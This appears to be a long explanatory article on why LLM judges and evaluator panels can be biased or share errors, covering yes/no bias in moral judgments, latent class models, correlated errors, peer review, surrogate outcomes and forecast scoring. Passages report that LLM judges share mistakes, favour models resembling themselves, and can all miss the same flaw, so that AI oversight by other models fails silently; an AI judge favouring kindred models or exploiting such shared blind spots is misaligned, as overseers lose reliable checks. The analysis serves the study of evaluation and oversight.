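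Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed up Cheung and colleagues' result with ten newer models, 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The models answered both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" about the same course of action. A model that leans towards "no" may be reacting to the word, to the option's position, or to the act of rejecting something. Huang separated these possibilities by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

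Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a total bias of only −0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero, so it would have passed the usual test of asking the question both ways. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whatever that answer affirmed. A yes/no question can hide such a pull because "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a bias against the word "yes" could cancel it out.

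Cheung and colleagues' last study suggests that the biases come from training a model for use as a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 with that training had both biases, but the version without it did not. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of how good a model's answers are, a common basis for such training, are not enough to detect these problems. A rater who sees only one version of a question cannot notice that the model would answer another version inconsistently.

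### Bias-bounded evaluation

Once a test has measured how strongly irrelevant changes affect a judge, someone still has to decide what to do with the scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose adjusting them so that the measured changes can have only a limited effect. They make many copies of a batch of answers, each with one answer altered in a way meant to preserve its substance, such as new formatting. The root-mean-square change in the scores is the judge's sensitivity, Δ. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The aim is that the adjusted scores of the original and altered batches differ by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In the version they use, this requires

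τ > Δ√(2/δ)

The shrinking, not the noise, makes a strict tolerance achievable, because shrinking reduces Δ. Feuer and colleagues present the noise as the part that reduces the effect of bias, but their formula sets only a maximum for the noise, and any smaller amount also satisfies the guarantee.

The two proposals from the start had average scores of 72 and 67 but true qualities of 60 and 66. Suppose that reformatting typically changes a score by 4 points, and that we want at most a 5% chance of a change above 10 points, treating each score separately. The formula requires a tolerance of at least 25, so the raw scores fail. If we move every score 70% of the way towards 50, the typical change Δ falls to 1.2 and the required tolerance to 7.6. We can then add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and still meet the 10-point limit. The two scores become 56.6 and 55.1 before the noise,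 and the worse proposal still scores higher about 98% of the time.

The method can discourage people from reading too much into a gap between scores, but it doesn't put items in the right order. Feuer and colleagues openly define their target, the "ideal judgment", as the one the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, which need not be correct.

Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 chatbot queries. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This correlation measures how much of each ranking survived, including any bias in it, not how accurate the ranking was. The guarantee covers only that batch of answers and the chosen changes, plus unknown biases whose effects are no larger than the measured ones. Nobody can check the size of a bias they haven't thought of, and Feuer and colleagues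 warn that the guarantee can mislead if the measurements miss a larger bias.

### Biases that the tests miss

Some biases go undetected because the test items are too easy. Huang found that wording matters most when a model is close to undecided. When a model strongly favours one course of action, it gives the same verdict however the question is worded. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas and seemed to have little bias overall, but in Huang's statistical model this was the result of two large biases in opposite directions.

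The limits of a rating scale can also mislead. Suppose an auditor adds a famous university's name to two proposals that a judge had rated 3.0 and 4.9 out of 5. The second can gain only 0.1, so the judge may seem less influenced by prestige when a proposal is strong, even if the smaller gain is due only to the scale's upper limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how prior scores affect LLM judges, checks for this kind of distortion. Downward shifts in ratings were larger near the top of a five-point scale, but ratings further from the top also fell, by 0.23 points on average, so the scale's limit did not fully explain the shifts.

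Someone also has to suspect that a feature biases the judge before they can test for it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording didn't explain the match, and reversing the order of presentation doesn't address it. The pattern emerged from comparing the judges' ratings with people's, not from changing an irrelevant feature and checking whether the judges' scores moved.

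Even when a test shows that an evaluator reacts to an irrelevant change, such as added length, removing that reaction may not improve the evaluator. Length can be a useful clue to quality when longer proposals tend to be better.

Finally, an evaluator can be perfectly consistent and wrong. The title of Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, makes this point about language models. Suppose a judge gives every soil-chemistry proposal 20 points too few because most such projects in its training data failed for reasons that no longer apply. Padding a proposal, reformatting it or moving it to the front of the list doesn't change the error, so it cancels out of every comparison between versions.

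## Does a panel of evaluators solve the problem?

A second judge, trained on different data, might rate soil chemistry proposals higher than the first judge does. The disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong. With three or more judges, a statistician can estimate how often each judge is right without knowing any of the right answers. But the estimates depend on an assumption about the judges' errors that language models often seem to violate.

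### Accuracy from agreement

The standard tool is a latent class model, which infers an unseen true category from how several evaluators agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, to estimate doctors' error rates without a record of the correct answers. Their method starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote. It estimates each evaluator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

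A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose three judges mark each proposal as good or bad, and judge i is right with probability p_i in either case. Suppose also that, once the true category is given, one judge's error says nothing about whether another judge errs. This is the assumption of conditional independence. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(1 and 2 agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

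If we write r_i for 2p_i − 1, the right-hand side becomes (1 + r₁r₂)/2. The agreement rate of judges 1 and 2 therefore gives the product r₁r₂, and the other two pairs give r₁r₃ and r₂r₃. Then

r₁² = (r₁r₂)(r₁r₃)/(r₂r₃)

and we can calculate everything on the right from the votes. If each pair agrees on 82% of proposals, each product is 0.64, so r₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Since r₁ could also be −0.8, we have to assume that the judges do better than chance.

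Two judges have only one agreement rate, which can't determine two accuracies. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough if doctors use both in two populations with different rates of disease, and each test has the same error rates in both populations. This too requires conditional independence.

Fuller models allow a judge to make one kind of error more often than the other. With three judges, these models have seven unknowns, two error rates per judge and the share of good proposals. The eight possible vote patterns provide exactly seven independent frequencies, so there is usually no information left to test the assumption.

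### What the judges have in common

Now suppose the three judges respond only to style. Each correctly identifies whether a proposal is polished 90% of the time, calls it good if it seems polished, and makes errors about style independently of the others. Any two judges agree on 82% of proposals, so the model estimates that each is 90% accurate.

That figure is correct for style. If style matches quality in 70% of the proposals, a judge is right about quality either when it reads a matching style correctly or when it misreads a misleading one:

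0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The real accuracy is 66%. If style matched quality in only half of the proposals, accuracy would be 50%, but the votes would follow exactly the same pattern.

The judges' errors are independent given the style but not given the quality, because all three tend to overrate weak but polished proposals. Any two judges are both wrong about quality on 25% of proposals, compared with about 12% for independent judges of the same accuracy. When all three agree, the model's estimated probability that they are right is 99.9%, but they are right only 70% of the time. A hundred such judges would identify the style of almost every proposal, but their majority would still be right about quality only 70% of the time.

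### Evidence from medicine and surveys

Latent class models are common in medicine, where many diseases have no perfect test. Researchers have sometimes been able to check the models' results. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) reports data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and also had a reliable reference diagnosis.

| Test | False positives, model | False positives, reference | Misses, model | Misses, reference |
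|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model underestimated both kinds of error for every test. Spencer explains this with Uebersax's 1988 result. In effect, the model's unseen category is the one that makes the tests' error rates as low as possible. If the test results depend on the true condition only through that category, and the tests detect the category better than chance, then the model's error rates can't be higher than the real ones. The three judges of style meet both conditions.

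A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates is an even clearer example. Researchers asked them in three different ways whether they had ever received a bad grade, and compared the answers with the university's records. The model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had received a D or an F, but the records showed that it missed 26.2%. Presumably many people who had forgotten a bad grade, or wanted to hide it, gave the same wrong answer each time, and the model counted those consistent answers as accurate.

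Sometimes it isn't clear what the unseen category should be. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft from the 1950s, treating the judge and jury as the two tests and the two crimes as the two populations. They estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, though with a standard error of about 40 percentage points. Spencer points out that "guilty" could mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it. Judge and jury heard the same evidence, so they could easily agree to convict an innocent person if the evidence against that person was strong.

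A model that allows the evaluators' errors to depend on each other may not solve the problem. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different accuracies. Van Smeden and colleagues later found in simulations that the usual tests of fit often miss violations of conditional independence.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of wrongly assuming conditional independence. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 500 people and five tests. Four were blood tests whose errors were related among infected people, and the fifth was a laboratory culture whose errors were independent of the others. When the model assumed conditional independence, its 95% intervals contained the culture's true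 specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) in only 8.3% of the datasets. When the model used the right form of dependence, they contained it in 96.9%.

The wrong model underestimated the specificity of the culture, the one test that erred independently, but estimated that of the four blood tests about right. It seems to have counted disagreements between the culture and the four related tests as errors by the culture. On a panel of judges, such a model could similarly underrate the member without the common bias.

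In real data, nobody knows which form of dependence is right. Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Three models that assumed different forms of dependence predicted the results almost equally well, but their estimates of the share of infected patients detected by the culture test were 60%, 67% and 74%.

### Errors that language models share

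These methods work only if the LLM judges on a panel err independently, and several studies have measured whether they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. LLM judges in that study gave higher marks to models that resembled the judge, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

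A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges we add, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with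 the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten small open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.60 for the three imaginary judges of style. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

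Question difficulty, which could make every judge wrong on the same questions, explained little of either result. Kohli attributed 6.8% of the gap to it, and when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, the average correlation among their frontier judges on those 400 pairs hardly changed.

A more serious objection is that some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and that accurate judges err independently on 4% of the items. Each judge would answer nearly all the mislabelled items correctly and be marked wrong. The judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, even though their real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected their estimate for the ten small judges, but those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels matter little. For judges that are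 right more than 90% of the time, bad labels could account for much of the correlation. Kohli used the majority votes of 100 people as the correct answers, so some of the errors that judges appear to share in that study may also be the people's.

Mixing different kinds of judges helps somewhat. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%. But all these comparisons required known answers. Nobody knows which verdicts on the thousand research proposals are errors, so nobody can calculate the correlation of the judges' errors.

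### Models built for unequal or related judges

Two recent methods try to get more out of a panel without correct answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a weight for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

Here s_i is the score of AI model i, and γ_k measures how sharply judge k responds to differences in score. A judge with γ close to zero votes almost at random, so its votes count for little. Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that enough comparisons determine every s_i and γ_k, apart from the choice of scale. In a test on chatbot data with ten LLM judges, weighting the judges this way raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996.

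The method is useful when some judges are careless. But the scores it identifies reflect whatever the judges consistently prefer, and the paper warns against reading γ "as a measure of objective correctness". The method also assumes that judges err independently given the scores and weights, and the paper leaves shared biases to future work. If most judges favour long answers, s will include that preference, and a judge that ignores length will get a low weight because it disagrees with the others.

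*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does model shared biases. It looks for several hidden factors behind the judges' scores, including quality and other influences such as a shared taste for wordiness. On 12 benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. However, separating the factors mathematically doesn't identify which one is quality. The version for numerical scores assumes that quality is the factor producing the strongest shared variation across judges. That is often reasonable, but for the three judges of style it would select style. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated items to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt.

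### Two score levels and three

Ranking AI models sometimes requires weaker assumptions than measuring their accuracy. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when an LLM judge's scores determine the correct ranking of several models that each answer many questions. They assume unlimited data, so noise does not affect the results.

With two levels, the judge passes or fails each answer. Suppose it passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If a share π of a model's answers is good, the judge passes a share of

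0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.5π

The judge passes 30% of bad answers and 80% of good ones, so every model's pass rate lies between 30% and 80%. The better the model, the closer its pass rate is to 80%. We can rank the models correctly without knowing these two rates, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones.

The argument requires each judge's error rates to be the same for every model, an assumption Vossler and colleagues call constancy. A weaker version lets a judge's error rates differ when it scores its own answers, and the ranking is still identified with at least two judges and four models.

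Constancy rules out the kind of bias that distorts rankings. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and usually 30% of bad ones, but one model writes so confidently that the judge passes 50% of its bad answers. If half of that model's answers are good, the judge passes 65% of them overall. A plainer model with 60% good answers has a pass rate of only 60%, so it ranks lower although it is better. For single proposals, constancy would mean that the judge passes all good ones at the same rate, whatever their length or subject.

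With three levels, the ranking is generally not identified even if constancy holds. We can plot each model's mix of scores as a point in a triangle whose corners represent always getting a 1, always a 2 and always a 3. The judge has a smaller triangle inside this one, whose corners are the mixes of scores it gives to answers truly worth 1, 2 and 3. Each model's point is an average of the judge's corners, weighted by how many answers of each kind the model wrote. We can locate the models' points from the scores, but not the judge's corners, and different corners can imply different rankings.

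Suppose models A and B each write 100 answers, and the table gives the numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s.

| Model | Judge's scores | True scores if the judge is always right | Average | True scores if the judge gives half the 3s a 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 30 | 30, 40, 30 | 2.00 | 30, 10, 60 | 2.30 |
| B | 10, 75, 15 | 10, 75, 15 | 2.05 | 10, 60, 30 | 2.20 |

The same scores could mean that model B is better, if the judge is always right, or that model A is better, if the judge gives half of the top answers a 2 and makes no other mistakes. In both cases the judge treats the two models alike. Adding judges doesn't solve this if we use only how often each judge gives each score. A latent class model also uses which judges agree on which answers, but it has to assume conditional independence, meaning that the judges' scores are independent of each other once we fix an answer's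 true score.

In practice the ranking is often clear because the models are far enough apart. Vossler and colleagues tested five benchmarks by gradually relaxing constancy in a Bayesian model. On three, the rankings hardly changed, and their correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems with three score levels, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, which has only two. Having only two score levels therefore does not protect the ranking when constancy is in doubt.

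Allowing for uncertainty about the judge also made the reported intervals more accurate. On Omni-MATH, the usual 95% intervals from resampling the data contained a model's true rank 37% of the time, while the Bayesian intervals contained it 74% of the time, which is still well short of 95%.

### Alarms from disagreement

A panel's answers can support some conclusions without any assumptions about how its members err. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes alarms that use only logic. If two graders give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

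The example has 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and the combined votes of the benchmark's authors, each chose the first answer, the second or a tie. They disagreed on nine comparisons, so they made at least nine errors between them, and at least one of them made five or more. Someone who required both graders to be more than 80% accurate would know that at least one had failed, but not which. The true number of errors was higher than this minimum, since the authors' votes alone differed from those of a group of human experts on 11 of the 25 comparisons.

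Corrada-Emmanuel claims a stronger result, that the two graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on each of the three kinds of comparison. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the threshold at 46%. The published counts don't support either figure. Suppose the first answer was really better in 6 comparisons and the second in 15, with 4 ties. One grader could then have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and the other on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. Both would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every kind of comparison, and they would still disagree nine times.

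The same logic applies to numerical scores. If two judges' average scores for a proposal settle 10 points apart and both are meant to measure the same quality, at least one has a bias of 5 points or more.

Agreement between graders does not show that they are right. If the two graders had agreed on all 25 comparisons, both could have been right every time or wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logical consistency can never reveal an error that all the graders share. A panel whose members all overrate polished proposals to the same degree would never set off the alarm.

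### Asking what the others will say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and also for a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. Both groups therefore predict a large vote for "yes", and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

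Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. A person who is unsure will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the actual yes vote is 60%, it is below the average prediction, so the method's answer is "no" even though most people said yes. The method can thus correct a majority, which the vote count alone could not justify.

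The method works only if people share roughly correct beliefs about how the vote would go in each case, answer honestly, and are numerous enough for the vote to be stable. An answer must also get more votes when it is true than when it is false. For the research proposals, some reviewers would have to know that their colleagues overrate polished writing and be able to judge the substance themselves. If the reviewers can perceive only style, a weak but polished proposal will get the same votes and predictions as a strong, polished one, and no rule for combining their answers can distinguish them.

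## What partial checks exist for research quality, moral acceptability and long-range outcomes?

When every reviewer misses the same thing, only evidence from outside the reviews can reveal it. People use proxies such as later citations for research quality, surveys for moral acceptability and early indicators for long-range outcomes. A proxy can reveal an evaluator's bias only if it doesn't share that bias, and it may have other biases.

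### Papers judged by two committees

Nobody can look up the quality of a research paper. Readers can verify some errors quickly, but a paper's originality and usefulness may take years to become clear. Conferences have to accept or reject papers within months, so they rely on reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets.

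Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger repeat from 2021. Both times, the chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
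| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement in 2021. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

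The committees agreed much less on the top papers. In 2021, they chose 29 and 25 papers for featured presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. The chairs also considered how widely a paper would interest people, so the lists did not reflect quality alone. Still, the small overlap suggests that picking the single highest-scoring item from a large pool is risky.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers to explain the different decisions. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. These cases come closest to a check against the truth, because anyone can confirm such a flaw once someone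 has pointed it out.

The rest of the experiment measures only scatter. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits each review score into a part common to all of the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's usual generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation once generosity is removed. They call the common part the paper's objective quality, but in the equation s = q + b + e it is q plus any bias that the reviewers share. They recognise this problem, and point out that two committees that both accepted papers for having many references would be consistent without being correct.

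This matters for LLM reviewers too, because researchers usually validate them against human reviewers. In 2014, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If their remaining differences were independent, a judge that reproduced exactly what human reviewers have in common would correlate with either committee at about √0.55, or 0.74. It would seem better than a second human committee, even though it would have every bias the reviewers share.

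*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shin and colleagues that LLM-written reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. This is a bias relative to experts, but the comparison can't show whether it makes the reviews worse, because that depends on whether experts give novelty the right weight.

### Citations seven years later

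Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 review scores with each paper's citation count by 2021. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. That may be true, but the near-zero correlation has other possible causes. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range. The committee also probably saw some other merit in the low-scoring papers it accepted, which would weaken the correlation further.

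Citation counts are biased too. They favour popular topics and miss uses outside academia, such as adoption by industry. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, and predicted them better than quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a clearly written paper makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, citations are a poor check on an evaluator that overrates clear writing, because both would favour the same papers.

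Agreement between reviewers might indicate which scores to trust. Rons and Spruyt (2006), in *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results*, compared expert ratings of research teams with citation measures at the University of Antwerp. In the five disciplines where experts agreed most, all 12 pairings of a rating with a citation measure were significantly correlated. In the three disciplines where they agreed least, only three pairings were. But the first group had 46 teams and the second only 18, so some of the difference is due to sample size.

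### Ideas that researchers carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas by having people carry them out, which nobody will do for the thousand proposals. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language models. An AI agent had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the papers from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had already rated the ideas alone.

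| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall rating fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Reviewers may be stricter with finished papers than with ideas, which would lower both groups' ratings. The 1.35-point difference between the two drops is therefore a better estimate than the AI ideas' drop alone of how much the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so the study is better evidence about reviewers than about what AI can do now.

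The written reviews help explain the drop. Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that a method would work and rated it on that basis. Once they had results, they could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives.

The AI ideas' novelty ratings also fell, by 1.05 points, which is odd because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The details may have revealed a closer resemblance to existing methods, or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. The second explanation would be a bias in the check itself. The later ratings are better informed than the earlier ones, but they are still reviewers' opinions. They also require a lot of work. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of research, and at the same rate the thousand proposals would take more than 100,000.

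### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof-checking software can establish that a mathematical proof is correct, but not how much it is worth. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. They fear that AI companies' push to solve such problems could undermine understanding.

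*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains how a correct proof can add little understanding. AI solutions may contain important new ideas, but they are often so messy and poorly motivated that mathematicians struggle to learn from them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs, and will change again. If he is right, the worth of a proof depends partly on standards that mathematicians have not yet settled.

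### Moral questions with several defensible answers

Surveys are the usual substitute for ground truth on moral questions, but what they can check depends on whether there are moral facts. Suppose an LLM judge rates the acceptability of reading a teenager's private messages at 30 out of 100, and parents in a survey rate it at 55 on average.

If "acceptable" just means "accepted by parents", the judge has a bias of −25, and surveying more parents makes the estimate more precise. If there is a moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, the parents are only another evaluator with an unknown bias. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and a judge that agreed with them would have passed this kind of check.

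Even if there are no moral facts, someone has to decide whether the teenagers' answers should count. The wording of the question may also affect the answers, as it did when researchers gave language models reworded versions of the same dilemmas.

A single person may also find more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a questionnaire makes people choose one. Suppose two groups of 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic. In group B, a third of those who find both answers reasonable choose "yes".

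| Group | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "yes" | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The questionnaire gives the same result for both groups, although more than twice as many people in group B would accept the label "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes a mistake, forced choices can't determine what people find reasonable unless the options cover every combination of answers someone might endorse. Adding the option "both are reasonable" would reveal the difference between the groups, but asking more people the same question would not.

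The missing information can change which LLM judge seems best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges with people's ratings of online comments. Raters could choose "not toxic or hard to say", and the data don't show how many of those who did would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decisions as the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. If 40% would, the figures were 42% and 100%. Mistral Small presumably called almost everything toxic, which would explain why its score changed so much.

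Allowing several correct answers doesn't eliminate bias. A judge that always chose the stricter of two reasonable ratings would never be wrong about any individual comment, but it could remove far more comments than people would.

### Early signs of distant outcomes

Predictions of long-range outcomes can eventually be checked, but too late to inform the decision. The usual substitute is an early outcome that tends to accompany the later one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports how companies use such measures, describes the simplest version as a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor. Athey and colleagues' more elaborate *surrogate index* uses historical data to predict the late outcome from several early ones, then applies that prediction to the people in a new experiment.

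Suppose a city wants to know whether tutoring ten-year-olds raises their earnings at age 40. Old records show that each extra point on a test at age 12 goes with an extra $200 a year at 40. In a randomised experiment, tutoring raises the test scores by 5 points, so an index based on the test alone gives an estimated effect of $1,000 a year. A real index would combine more early outcomes, such as attendance and grades.

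*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that tutored and untutored children have no hidden differences at the start, an assumption that random assignment satisfies. The second, *surrogacy*, is that once we know a child's background and early outcomes, knowing whether the child was tutored doesn't help us predict later earnings. The third, *comparability*, is that early outcomes predict earnings in the experiment as they did in the old records. As *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains, surrogacy and comparability both require the link between short-term and long-term outcomes to stay the same.

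Surrogacy can fail without any sign in the data. The old records lack the tutoring programme, and the experiment lacks earnings, so only test scores appear in both. If the tutors only taught children how to pass the test, scores would still rise by 5 points and the index would still estimate a $1,000 effect on earnings, even if the true effect were zero. Nobody could discover this until the children were old enough for their earnings to be measured.

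Hidden causes are another problem. Perhaps ambitious parents improve both their children's test scores and their later careers, so that a point gained through tutoring is worth much less than $200. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes makes the index overestimate long-term effects. The index can even get the direction of an effect wrong, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change might increase customers' short-term engagement but reduce the number who stay in the long run.

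Including more early outcomes can make surrogacy more plausible. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) assumed that price discounts affect long-term revenue only through things the company can observe early, such as how much content customers consume. But if customers also learn to wait for the next discount, the early data may not show it. The mathematicians' complaint is similar. Solved problems were a good surrogate for insight when people solved them, but AI may have changed that relationship.

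### Scoring forecasts, and scoring forecasters against each other

A more direct check is to record forecasts and wait. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, but neither result shows that the forecaster was biased, since events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen.

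Many forecasts together are more informative than one. If an evaluator gives 20% to each of 100 unrelated events and 35 of them happen, its forecasts were about 15 percentage points too low on average, give or take 5. For questions about 2060, this check would take more than three decades. The events might also be related, because a single war or invention could decide dozens of them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) names slow feedback and the lack of good proxies as obstacles to useful forecasts of catastrophes that threaten humanity's future.

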